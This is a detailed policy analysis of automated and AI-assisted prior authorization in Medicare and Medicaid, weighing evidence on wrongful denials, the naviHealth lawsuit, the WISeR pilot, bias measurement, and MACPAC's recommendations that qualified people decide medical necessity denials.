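*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in June 2026, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The report covered 19 companies with 29.3 million enrollees, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies denied 12% of the requests. People appealed 18% of those denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

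NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation, both higher rates than the others had.

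The inspector general concluded from these high reversal rates that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 95% reversal rate among appeals may not hold for all denials. Of every 100 denials, about 18 led to an appeal and 17 to a reversal. It is unknown how many of the 82 that weren't appealed were wrong.

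The figures on naviHealth are even weaker evidence about software. Its reversal rate was barely above the overall one, and its higher denial rate may partly reflect which patients it handled. Insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of the rest, so a contractor with more nursing home residents would deny more often even if it judged every case the same way. The inspector general's stated concern was whether insurers train and oversee their contractors properly. The companion report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found lower reversal rates for long-term care hospitals (36%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (43%). Individual insurers' reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%.

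The best-known lawsuit in this field also involves NaviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing that patient with earlier ones. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the tool's estimates in place of physicians' judgment to cut off care. They also alleged a 90% error rate, which they based on how often appeals succeeded, so the figure has the same weakness as the 95% above. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

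In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the surviving claims concern whether it kept that promise. The ruling did not address whether nH Predict was accurate, and a court could decide the case based on who made the decisions without establishing how often the tool was wrong.

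Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of blanket denials made with AI's help have increased in recent years. But lawsuits and news coverage encourage people to report such cases, so the reports could increase faster than the denials do.

### The first months of WISeR

WISeR, the federal test of AI-supported prior authorization in traditional Medicare, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including spinal injections for pain. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, stresses that the program combines AI with human clinical review and cautions against describing it as AI deciding alone.

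Private companies run the reviews, and critics object to how CMS pays them. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (Yaver, 2026) summarizes an April report on Washington State from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. By that account, the company reviewing requests there earns more for each claim it denies, on the assumption that the denied care was waste. That contract would give the company a reason to deny too much even if it used no AI.

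The same report found that older patients in Washington were waiting two to four times as long for covered procedures as before. Approval of routine care could take 15 to 20 days instead of the advertised three. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval first. He drove back about a month later to get the injection, bringing his total driving time to ten hours. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, he didn't go.

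CMS defends the program as a way to save money and protect patients from unsafe or unneeded care. Federal officials say they chose these services because such care is prone to fraud or misuse. Yaver, a critic of the program, accepts that traditional Medicare pays for some care patients don't need, because it pays providers for each service, but she objects that prior authorization is too blunt a remedy. Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democratic lawmakers asked CMS in June to release more data.

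The delays are a harm, and as in Curry's case, review can make a patient wait longer and travel more for care that nobody denied. But it is hard to tell from WISeR what AI adds, because traditional Medicare had rarely required approval before, and patients in the six states went from almost no review to review with AI. Curry would probably have made an extra trip even if nurses had run the program without AI. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of review itself, CMS would need to review the same services without AI in some places. Some of the early delays may also come from a hurried start and could shrink as clinics learn the rules.

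### How a tool reaches the wrong answer

Researchers and the people MACPAC interviewed can describe how mistakes arise, even though the effect on denials hasn't been measured. One source is unrepresentative training data. A provider representative warned MACPAC that commercial insurance data don't reflect the complex patients and services in Medicaid. Data mostly from employed adults will include few requests for a tilting wheelchair or 40 hours a week of help at home, so a model trained on them has little basis for evaluating such requests.

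Medicaid patients may also have less of a "digital footprint", such as electronic health records, than other people, according to a state official who spoke to MACPAC. If the back patient in the MRI example did her six weeks of therapy at a clinic that keeps paper charts, a program searching her electronic record would not find it, and neither would a reviewer who relies on the same record.

Other facts are missing from almost everyone's record. Stanford Law School gives the example of tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital. These tools rarely have data on the help available at home, so two patients with the same broken hip and the same test results may get the same discharge date, even if one has a daughter at home and the other lives alone.

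A request can also lose information before any tool processes it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that covers imaging when a patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. When the calculation includes every diagnosis the physician is still considering, the risk is 5.57% and the insurer approves the scan. But a request typically includes a diagnosis code, which presents one possibility as settled. If the most likely diagnosis is mild, a program that uses only the code could put the risk below 2% and recommend against the scan, even though the code was the best single guess.

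Programming mistakes are simpler, but they can do more damage than a careless reviewer because a faulty rule gets every matching file wrong until someone notices. The state algorithm's coding error, for example, led to denials for large numbers of people. Models can also apply outdated coverage policy because their training data may not include an insurer's recent changes, as Mello and colleagues point out.

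Mello and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in the tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. These tools may base their predictions on the insurer's past decisions. If a plan usually upholds its denials of home care, the tool will rate new home care appeals as very unlikely to succeed, providers will stop filing them, and the plan will have even less reason to change. A significant share of insurers don't document their models' accuracy or test them for bias, so many could not say how often any of this happens.

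### Measuring bias

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of bias in health care software, though the program it examined did not decide coverage. Hospitals used the program to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underrated Black patients' need. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the gap would raise the Black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

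The program had predicted costs quite accurately for both groups, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. A prior authorization model that predicts a plan's past decisions could go wrong in the same way. MACPAC cites research that found AI models are more likely to misdiagnose Medicaid patients and members of racial minorities when the training data don't represent them.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested their own company's tool, which uses language models to recommend either approving a request or passing it to a person. They compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of experienced nurses on 7,166 real cases under 27 sets of criteria. They checked whether the tool disagreed with the nurses more often for some groups of patients. They did not compare approval rates, because men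 and women or younger and older patients may have different needs. They decided in advance that a gap of up to five percentage points would not matter in practice.

For most comparisons, the gap was reliably within that limit. The researchers acknowledge that too few patients had a recorded race for the study to reach a conclusion about race.

This is more than most vendors have shown, but the test could miss the kinds of bias that matter most in Medicaid. It treats the nurses' decisions as correct, so a tool that copied a nurse's prejudice would score perfectly. It also combines wrong approvals and needless delays into one error rate. Suppose the tool wrongly approves 6% of requests from one group and needlessly holds up 2%, while for another group it wrongly approves 2% and needlessly holds up 6%. Both groups have an error rate of 8%, but the second faces needless delays three times as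 often. The researchers also left out patients aged 21 and under because they had few patients that young, though children make up a large part of Medicaid.

### The comparison nobody has made

MACPAC's chapter says that evidence from other insurance programs shows automation "may increase adverse determination rates". In the next sentence, citing Mello and colleagues, it says that no study has compared denials or wrongful denials with and without automation. These statements are consistent only because the first says "may". The evidence for the first appears to be the Senate's figures on UnitedHealthcare. It would have been clearer to say that denials doubled at one insurer while it automated, and that nobody has established why.

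Mello and colleagues define wrongful denials as "those reversed on appeal", in a passage quoted by Becker's in *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. This definition is practical because insurers already record reversals. But people appeal so few denials that it would miss most mistakes, and the count would change whenever appealing became easier.

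In a New York State study reported by Healthcare Dive, the share of appealed denials that were overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. Insurers may have been making more mistakes, or providers may have become better at appealing, perhaps with software that writes the letters. Healthcare Dive lists human error, outdated clinical criteria and misconduct by payers among the possible causes.

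The closest thing to a comparison with and without automation comes from the provider's side. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* compares 4,148 requests for radiation treatment for cancer with 2,403 later ones that staff submitted through an automated platform. Initial denials fell from 7.6% to 2.6%. They fell at every payer listed, though the change at one could have been chance. Physicians prescribed the major types of treatment about as often as before, so they don't seem to have gotten more approvals by asking for less.

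Because the comparison group came from an earlier period, changes at the payers could account for some of the improvement. The study also did not examine software that payers use to judge requests, but it does show why total denial rates are a poor test of such software. If many clinics adopted tools like this one, denials would fall overall, and a payer's published denial rate could improve even while its own software made more mistakes.

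A plan could fairly easily run the missing study by introducing its software for wheelchair requests in half of its regions, chosen at random, and waiting a year in the others. Physicians who didn't know which requests had gone through the software would then review a sample of denials from both groups. Insurers have the necessary files but haven't published such a study yet.

In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each Medicare Advantage request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general lists the recommendation as not yet carried out. The data would let researchers compare naviHealth with other contractors on similar patients, but wouldn't show which requests had gone through an algorithm unless CMS also required insurers to record that.

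## Which decisions count as adverse determinations of medical necessity

Under MACPAC's recommendations, software could still deny a request for an administrative reason, but only a person could deny it for lack of medical necessity. Whether a patient is entitled to human review therefore depends on the plan's reason for the denial.

The managed care regulation, which Jones and Rogers quote in MACPAC's chapter, applies to "any decision to deny a service authorization request" and to decisions to authorize a service "in an amount, duration, or scope that is less than ...". A plan that approves only part of a request has therefore made an adverse determination about the rest.

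The regulation's sentence doesn't mention reasons for denial. The distinction between administrative denials, such as those for an incomplete form, and medical necessity denials comes from MACPAC's chapter. Lack of coverage is an unusual administrative reason because the provider can't fix it by sending more documents, as it could with an incomplete form.

A plan first establishes whether it covers the benefit. Killingsworth, who had experience of litigation on these questions, told her colleagues in April that "you don't even get to medical necessity if a benefit isn't covered", according to the MACPAC transcript. For example, if a program doesn't cover dentures for adults, the plan can refuse them without assessing whether the patient needs them.

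### Five cases from the April meeting

The April draft did not yet limit human review to medical necessity denials. Brown and two other commissioners, Tim Hill and Carolyn Ingram, worried that people would have to review denials that require no judgment.

Brown gave the example of a provider who requests six x-rays when the program pays for two, and thought the program should simply be able to state its limit. Under the final wording, software could deny the other four if two is a fixed limit on the benefit. If two is only the usual number, and the program pays for more when a patient needs them, a person must decide. Killingsworth noted that children and adults may have different benefits, so the answer can also depend on the patient's age. Medicaid generally requires states to cover treatment that a patient under 21 needs, even beyond the limits for adults. Software that applied the two-x-ray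 limit to a ten-year-old could therefore deny care without anyone considering whether the child needed it.

Ingram asked about a patient whose provider requests three months of residential treatment and whose plan approves two. She didn't consider this a "full-on denial", because the patient still gets the benefit. Killingsworth replied that in Medicaid an approval for less time or lower intensity is an adverse determination. A person must make the decision in this case, because the plan is predicting that the patient won't need the third month. If the benefit covered only two months, refusing the third would be an administrative decision.

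Heaphy described someone who needs 20 hours of personal care and gets 15. If those are weekly hours, the cut is about 43 minutes a day, and he pointed out that the person may have no help getting to the bathroom. A human must make this decision too. The case is harder if a formula sets the hours, for example by scoring an assessment and placing the patient in a 15-hour tier. Because the score is an estimate of how much help this patient needs, a reduction based on it is better understood as a judgment of medical necessity, though a plan might call the tier a benefit limit.

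Heaphy's other example was a plan approving a different wheelchair from the one he requested. He might be unable to use his elevator in it, and it would sit unused. A person must make this decision because the plan has refused the requested chair on the ground that another is adequate. That person could still decide wrongly. MACPAC describes medical necessity in terms of illness and injury, which hardly covers whether a patient can use his elevator, although the regulation also refers to needs for long-term services and supports. McCarthy thought that even an ordinary algorithm would probably deny most of the special parts that make a wheelchair usable.

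Ingram also asked about a plan that refuses brand-name Adderall but allows the generic. Software could probably make that substitution alone, because commissioners generally treated drugs as outside the recommendations. Without that exclusion, the answer would depend on the patient. For most people the generic is the same treatment, but McCarthy noted in March that some patients say they can't take a generic because of its filler or dye (transcript of MACPAC's *Public Meeting*, 2026). If a physician ordered the brand for that reason, refusing it would overrule a clinical judgment, much as with the wheelchair.

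Heaphy and Killingsworth were right about reductions, and the regulation's wording is hard to reconcile with Ingram's view. Brown and Hill were right that a clinician adds nothing when the program refuses a service it never covers. The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. Killingsworth didn't want people to review requests clearly outside a covered benefit, and Heaphy wanted AI to find administrative problems first so that someone could fix them quickly.

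Part of Brown's concern was that having to call about every denial or change would overwhelm a state's drug program. Commissioner April Hartman, a physician, asked whether the proposal required an immediate conversation with the provider or only an expert review of the denial. Katherine Rogers of MACPAC's staff read out the managed care rule, which specifies who must make the decision but doesn't require a call.

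McCarthy still found the recommendations too broad. He suggested excluding drugs, or starting with care at home and in the community as a kind of pilot. Commissioner Michael Nardone objected that most processes using AI already included human review, and that a narrower recommendation would fail to support that review for the services left out. MACPAC kept the full range of services and instead limited the recommendations to certain reasons for denial.

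### From the April draft to the May vote

The April 9 slides by Jones and Rogers contain the draft text, and their May 7 slides contain the text marked "as approved". The differences that affect scope are small.

| Passage | April 9 draft | May 7, as approved |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care: reason for the denial | No limit | "for determinations of medical necessity" |
| Managed care: partial approvals | Mentions only decisions "to deny service authorizations" | Adds approvals of less than the provider requested |
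| Managed care: basis for the decision | "determinations of individual medical necessity" | "individualized determinations of medical necessity" |
| Fee-for-service: reason for the denial | No limit | "for determinations of medical necessity" |
| Fee-for-service: partial approvals | Included | Included |

The managed care text became broader in one respect and narrower in another. Before the May meeting, staff added partial approvals, which settled Ingram's question about the two months of treatment.

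The medical necessity limit took longer to add. Commissioner Adrienne McFadden had suggested in April that MACPAC name medical necessity denials specifically, but the draft that Patrick Jones read out on May 7 still didn't. Killingsworth then proposed putting "based on medical necessity" after the word "requested", according to MACPAC's transcript. There, the phrase might have seemed to apply only to partial approvals, not outright denials. Staff moved it to the front, where it applies to both. Jones said this also avoided implying that MACPAC wanted to change the text of the managed care regulation.

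The final wording still has a gap. The new phrase is in the first sentence of Recommendation 2.1, but MACPAC does not repeat the limit in the next sentence, where it asks CMS to clarify that "adverse determinations may not be made by automation tools alone". Since the chapter uses "adverse determination" for full and partial denials generally, a literal reader could conclude that software alone may not even reject an incomplete form. Rogers had suggested putting the limit in the second sentence, which would have prevented the problem. The commissioners' discussion clearly supports the narrower meaning, but CMS would need to state it in its guidance.

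The recommendations would also leave managed care and fee-for-service with differently worded rules. The managed care regulation would still cover "any decision" to deny, while the new fee-for-service regulation would cover only adverse determinations of medical necessity. A managed care patient could argue that the existing regulation already requires a person to make administrative denials too, and the guidance MACPAC wants might not settle that question. The narrower wording has a precedent in Medicare Advantage. According to MACPAC's transcript, staff told commissioners in March that the Medicare Advantage rule requires expert review when a plan expects to issue an adverse "medical necessity decision".

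### Whether a plan could relabel a denial

A plan that wanted to avoid paying for human review could try to classify more of its denials as administrative. This would be easy for some requests, such as the earlier MRI example, where the plan's criteria call for six weeks of physical therapy and the program finds the therapy field blank. The plan could record the request as incomplete and let software reject it, or it could record that the patient doesn't meet the criteria, in which case a person would have to decide.

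Hartman described a similar problem from her own practice, when she waited on hold to find out why a plan had denied a request and learned that it wanted an x-ray first. An x-ray requirement is a clinical criterion because its purpose is to show whether the patient needs the next step, whereas a missing signature has no bearing on that need. A sensible rule would treat a denial as a medical necessity denial whenever the missing item bears on the patient's condition, however the plan labels the denial.

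Even when an insurer honestly labels a denial as one for missing documents, the denial can involve a judgment, because someone or something has to weigh the evidence in a file to decide that there isn't enough. Some of the wrong denials in the inspector general's 2022 review were for missing documents that the insurer didn't need.

Published denial rates wouldn't show whether a plan had relabeled medical necessity denials as incomplete requests. For example, a plan might receive 1,000 requests and deny 140, including 100 for lack of medical necessity. If it relabeled 30 of those 100 as incomplete, people would review 70 denials instead of 100, but the published rate would still be 14%.

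The tactic has limits, because a provider can answer an "incomplete" denial by sending the document, and the plan then has to decide the request. Payers must also give a specific reason for each denial, which leaves a written record of a false label. Calling a service "not covered" is more dangerous for the patient, because resubmitting won't help and the family may not know that an exception exists. Jones and Rogers report no plan that relabels denials to avoid review. But their research on automated decisions focused on medical necessity, so it would probably have missed the practice. A state could look for it by asking plans to count denials by reason and having clinicians check a sample of the administrative denials.

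### Drugs, claims, appeals and the writing of criteria

Brown argued for leaving drugs out because states already have a process for them. Software checks the patient's history to see whether other drugs have failed, and either approves the request or sends it back to the physician. He also pointed out that the fee-for-service section MACPAC wants to amend excludes drugs. Nardone was less sure which decisions count as adverse. He said it seemed to him an adverse decision when a pharmacy system rejects a refill because it is too soon after the last one.

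The final recommendations don't mention drugs. The exclusion Brown cited is in the fee-for-service regulation, but not in the managed care sentence that MACPAC quotes. The chapter also lists prescription medications among the types of care for which patients could benefit from Recommendation 2.2, which adds to the confusion. Most drug requests are probably outside the fee-for-service recommendation, but CMS would have to clarify their status in managed care.

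Claims processing is more clearly excluded. Hill asked about the automatic checks that payers run on bills after care, such as those that deny payment for "never events" (serious mistakes that should not happen) or for work on a limb that surgeons had already amputated. Rogers replied that the regulation concerns prior authorization, and Hill accepted that limit. The distinction makes sense for patients because they have usually had the care by the time a payer refuses a claim, so the dispute is mostly about who pays.

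MACPAC did not study automation in appeals, and the human review requirement in Recommendations 2.1 and 2.2 applies to the decision on the original request. Recommendation 2.1 would have CMS confirm that existing rules on denials apply when a plan uses automation, so patients would still be entitled to the reasons for a denial and, on request, the criteria. Those may not be enough to contest a decision by a complex model. Heaphy worried that patients couldn't appeal properly if the information behind the denial was proprietary.

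The exclusion that could have the largest effect is the use of AI to write clinical criteria. In March, Commissioner Anne Karl distinguished between a tool that applies existing criteria to a patient and one that creates the criteria, for example by analyzing medical literature and large sets of health data to predict who will benefit from a treatment. She was more worried about tools that create criteria, partly because their training data might be inaccurate. Commissioner Jennifer Gerstorff, an actuary, also thought these tools posed a greater risk to patients, but she added that missing or inconsistent data could cause errors when a tool applies criteria too.

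Their concern exposes a weakness in relying on human review. If a plan adopts an AI-written criterion that wrongly excludes tilting wheelchair seats for most patients, a reviewer who follows it will repeatedly refuse the seat while complying with the plan's policy. The requirement for individualized decisions might lead some reviewers to make exceptions, but it wouldn't correct the criterion. Killingsworth added that clinicians can't know what they have to prove if a plan doesn't disclose its AI-generated criteria.

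McFadden pointed out that secrecy is not new, since reviewers already use commercial guidelines, such as those from Milliman and InterQual, that outsiders must buy to read. She thought plans could disclose which guidelines their algorithms use, but feared that requiring every detail would stifle innovation. According to Jones and Rogers, CMS guidance bars Medicare Advantage plans from using AI to shift coverage criteria over time or to apply internal criteria that aren't public. CMS has acknowledged that it has no guidance specific to Medicaid. A plan could have physicians check a new criterion before using it, which would cost far less than having them review every denial that follows. Recommendations 2.1 and 2.2 wouldn't require that check.

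## The requirement that a qualified person decide denials

Under an existing federal regulation, 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), each state's contract with a Medicaid managed care plan must require that any decision to deny or reduce a requested service "be made by an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's medical, behavioral health or long-term care needs. The government's online copy, eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services*, contained that wording on July 8, 2026. The requirement doesn't mention software. Recommendations 2.1 and 2.2 both build on it.

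### Whether an "individual" has to be human

In ordinary English, an "individual" with expertise in someone's needs is a person. Another paragraph of the same section supports this reading. It bars states from letting plans pay "individuals or entities" in ways that reward them for denying necessary care. CMS added "entities" there to cover companies too, so "individual" alone presumably means a human being.

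An older copy of the regulation on the legal website Chanrobles assigns the decision to "a health care professional who has appropriate clinical expertise" in treating the patient's condition. That wording clearly excludes software. CMS reissued the section in 2016, and the current text uses "individual" instead and refers to long-term services and supports. CMS probably wanted people who know home care to be able to decide requests for it, and is unlikely to have had software in mind. But a plan's lawyer could cite the change to argue that the regulation no longer excludes software.

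Jones and Rogers agree that "individual" suggests a human. They consider the regulation's text unclear because it doesn't explicitly bar automated systems from making adverse determinations or state whether those systems may approve requests. The people MACPAC interviewed also didn't identify the regulation as clear federal guidance on automation.

The word "made" is somewhat open to interpretation. Suppose a plan's medical director reviews a program's rules for power wheelchairs, approves them, and lets the program issue every denial that follows. The plan could claim that the director made all those decisions in advance. No sentence in the regulation explicitly rules out this reading, but it is strained, since the regulation covers "any decision" and calls for expertise in the enrollee's needs, which the director never looked at.

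The uncertainty about approvals is easier to resolve, because the regulation restricts only denials and reductions. Some states and plans told MACPAC that they hesitate to automate because later federal rules might force them to rebuild their systems. A clear statement that software may approve requests could encourage them to go ahead.

CMS could have settled both points in its 2024 interoperability rule. According to Jones and Rogers, CMS acknowledged in its response to public comments that automation could play a part in authorization decisions, but it did not change the regulation's wording. A summary by the consulting firm McDermott+, *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule*, lists payers' use of algorithms and AI to make these decisions among the subjects CMS did not address. The two accounts are compatible if CMS recognized the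 practice without setting any requirements for it.

### What Recommendation 2.1 would clarify

The guidance would have a person "review and authorize" every medical necessity denial, so the medical director in the wheelchair example could no longer approve the program once and then leave the denials to it.

MACPAC asks CMS to add three clarifications:

- Automation tools alone may not make adverse determinations.
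- Each adverse determination must come from an individualized determination of medical necessity.
- All existing requirements for adverse determinations apply whether or not the plan used automation.

Jones and Rogers discuss the last of these mainly in connection with denial notices, but it could have broader effects. The managed care section also requires plans to apply their criteria consistently and to consult the requesting provider when appropriate. Its limit on rewarding denials applies to companies as well as people. If CMS confirmed that automation vendors are covered, a Medicaid plan could not pay a software company more for each request it helped deny. Critics of WISeR, the Medicare test program, object to a similar payment arrangement in Washington State.

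The guidance might weaken the regulation by having a person "authorize" a decision rather than "make" it, because someone can authorize a decision by signing off on an answer that software has already given, without working it out. MACPAC's wording matches how plans describe their current process, but CMS could keep the stronger meaning by stating that the reviewer must reach an independent judgment.

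### What makes a determination individualized

Suppose an 80-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Software compares her age, diagnosis and living situation with those of past patients and predicts that she will need 16 days of care. On day 16, her therapist notes that she still can't get out of bed without help. If the plan stops paying because the 16 days are up, it has relied on what happened to other patients. To make an individualized determination, the plan would start from the therapist's note and consider whether she still needs this level of care.

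CMS used a similar case to explain the rules for Medicare Advantage. In a February 6, 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, it told plans that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone. The plan must reassess the patient before it sends the notice ending coverage, and must find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care when the services end. If she appeals, the plan has to show that ending coverage was correct. CMS also told plans that they can't rely on an algorithm alone to deny a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay.

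An accurate prediction can still be a bad basis for ending care. If a model correctly estimates that the median stay for similar patients is 16 days, and past stays matched what those patients needed, a plan that stopped paying for everyone on day 16 would stop too early for nearly half of its patients.

The requirement that a determination be individualized is separate from the requirement that a human make it. A physician who ended the woman's coverage because of the 16-day figure, without opening her file, would meet only the requirement for a human decision. A program that read the therapist's notes and compared them with the coverage criteria might meet only the requirement for an individualized decision, so MACPAC needs both clarifications.

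The requirement for individualized decisions has less support in the Medicaid rules than the requirement for human review. A Medicare Advantage regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), requires plans to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Medicaid managed care section has no comparable general requirement. It does require plans to authorize long-term services according to the patient's current needs assessment, and it forbids them to deny a required service arbitrarily because of a diagnosis. CMS could reasonably infer a broader duty from these provisions and from the reference to the enrollee's needs. But a plan that denied an MRI could object that CMS had created a new requirement and called it a clarification. Jones and Rogers write that Recommendation 2.1 would impose no new requirement on states, a claim that is easier to defend for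 human review than for individualized decisions.

### Why fee-for-service needs a new regulation

A federal agency can issue guidance to explain an existing rule, but to create a binding duty it generally has to propose a regulation, take public comments and publish a final version. CMS can use guidance, which is quicker, in managed care because it already has a rule there to interpret.

Federal rules for fee-for-service Medicaid don't require a qualified person to decide prior authorization denials. On August 13, 2026, two months after MACPAC published its report, the relevant section of eCFR's *Requirements and Limits Applicable to All Services*, 42 CFR 440.230, still required states to meet deadlines, notify patients, offer them a fair hearing and publish figures on their decisions, but it didn't specify who must make those decisions. The section also lets states limit services according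 to criteria such as medical necessity, so a state could meet all its requirements and still let software refuse a power wheelchair on medical grounds. Jones and Rogers found a separate rule that requires health professionals to review the appropriateness and quality of Medicaid services, but it isn't tied to prior authorization.

Recommendation 2.2 would add to the fee-for-service rules nearly the same sentence that managed care already has, which doesn't mention automation. Jones and Rogers suggest that CMS could use the preamble, the commentary published with a regulation, to explain how the sentence applies to automation. MACPAC would thus copy wording that it finds unclear in managed care and rely on the preamble to clarify it. Since CMS would have to write new text anyway, it would be better for the regulation itself to ban denials by software alone.

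Writing a regulation would also take longer. CMS proposed its main Medicare Advantage rule on these subjects in December 2022, received nearly a thousand comments, and published the final version, *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), in April 2023. Plans had to comply from January 2024, about 13 months after the proposal.

### Medicare Advantage as a model

MACPAC presents both recommendations as a way to bring Medicaid closer to Medicare Advantage, where the rules are more specific.

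| | Medicaid managed care | Fee-for-service Medicaid | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a medical necessity denial | An individual with appropriate expertise makes it | No requirement | A physician or other appropriate health professional reviews it |
| Reviewer's license | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must be current and unrestricted |
| Timing of the review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Before the plan issues the decision |
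| Patient information behind the decision | Current needs assessment, for long-term services | Not mentioned | Medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes |
| CMS guidance on algorithms | None specific to Medicaid | None specific to Medicaid | Answers of February 2024 |

If a Medicare Advantage plan expects to deny a request fully or partly on medical grounds, 42 CFR 422.566(d) requires a qualified professional to review it before the plan issues the decision. A plan can't send out denials written by software and have a physician check a sample the following month. The Medicaid managed care sentence probably has the same effect, because a person can hardly "make" a decision that the plan has already issued. CMS could remove the doubt by adding the word "before" to its guidance.

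CMS has also applied these rules to commercial guideline products such as InterQual. In the 2023 rule, CMS allowed plans to use such products to help develop internal criteria where Medicare's own are incomplete, but required plans to base each decision on the patient's circumstances instead of relying on software that ignores those circumstances. The 2024 memo makes the plan responsible for ensuring that any algorithm it uses complies.

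These answers don't automatically carry over to Medicaid. The law firm Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* concludes that CMS would need to take a position on managed care plans' use of these tools before further restrictions applied in Medicaid. According to Jones and Rogers, when states and plans have asked about automation, CMS has pointed them to the Medicare guidance as a resource. A company that runs both Medicare and Medicaid plans might follow the Medicare rules in both, but a Medicaid patient probably couldn't win an appeal by citing them.

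The stricter rules also didn't end doubtful denials in Medicare Advantage. They had been in force for five months when insurers issued the June 2024 nursing facility denials that the inspector general later examined. Insurers reversed 95% of those that people appealed. Some of these reversals may have followed new evidence, and it isn't known how well the insurers were complying with the rules. But a Medicaid rule with the same wording could easily leave many wrong denials in place.

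### What counts as appropriate expertise

MACPAC doesn't define "appropriate expertise", although commissioners Hartman and Gerstorff called for matching reviewers' expertise and credentials to the requests they decide. For Medicare Advantage, CMS chose a flexible standard for how closely a reviewer's expertise must match the request.

Many commenters on the 2023 rule wanted the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating physician. They argued that "expertise" was too vague, and one noted that anyone can verify a specialty from a physician's credentials. Insurers replied that this would be expensive and sometimes impossible. One commenter pointed out that some areas have only one or two specialists of a given type, who might have a financial interest in the care under review.

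CMS sided mostly with the insurers. A reviewer from another specialty needs specialized training, certification or clinical experience in the relevant field, and the plan decides case by case who qualifies. A plan could have a respiratory therapist review a request for a home nebulizer, which turns medicine into an inhaled mist, before denying it. CMS listed a rehabilitation physician, a neurosurgeon, a physical therapist and a rehabilitation nurse as possible reviewers for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital.

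The requirement is harder to apply when an orthopedist reviews a chiropractor's request for 12 more visits for a patient with back pain. The Medicaid regulation requires expertise in the patient's needs, not in the provider's profession, so the orthopedist probably qualifies. An orthopedist knows the spine well but may know little about what 12 more sessions of manipulation would achieve, and may favor other treatments. A chiropractor would know more about the sessions but might approve them too readily.

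Medicare's quality improvement organizations, the contractors that review the quality and necessity of services, handle this by requiring consultation. Under a rule in the eCFR, their physician reviewers must generally consult a peer of a non-physician practitioner before denying that practitioner's care. A related eCFR provision lets such practitioners review services by others in their own field. Medicaid plans could adopt the consultation requirement for treatments outside the reviewer's training. An orthopedist would still decide whether to deny extra chiropractic visits, but a chiropractor could first explain their purpose.

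For long-term care, matching the reviewer's medical specialty to the patient's condition may be the wrong approach. A neurologist who understands multiple sclerosis may not know how long it takes to bathe and dress someone who has it. An occupational therapist or an experienced home care nurse could better judge a cut from 20 hours of personal care to 15. The current Medicaid wording allows for this by including expertise in long-term services and supports, whereas the older text required a health care professional with clinical expertise.

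The reviewer also needs to know what medical necessity covers. The managed care regulation requires each contract to define it in a way that addresses whether people who receive long-term services can enjoy "the benefits of community living". That gives a reviewer good reason to consider whether Commissioner Heaphy could use his elevator in the wheelchair his plan prefers, which someone who knew only the clinical criteria might overlook.

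If CMS adopts the flexible Medicare standard, states will need a way to check how plans apply it. Plans could record the reviewer's profession, training and relevant experience with each denial. A state that found one family physician deciding requests for wheelchairs, psychiatric care and children's speech therapy would have a reason to investigate.

### Whether the requirement would cost little

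MACPAC's argument for the two recommendations has three premises. Automated tools can deny care wrongly, a qualified person can recognize and correct the tools' mistakes, and most payers already have people review denials, so requiring it would add little cost. Earlier evidence on programming errors and unrepresentative data supports the first premise but doesn't establish how often errors occur. The second premise depends on how carefully people check the software's proposals.

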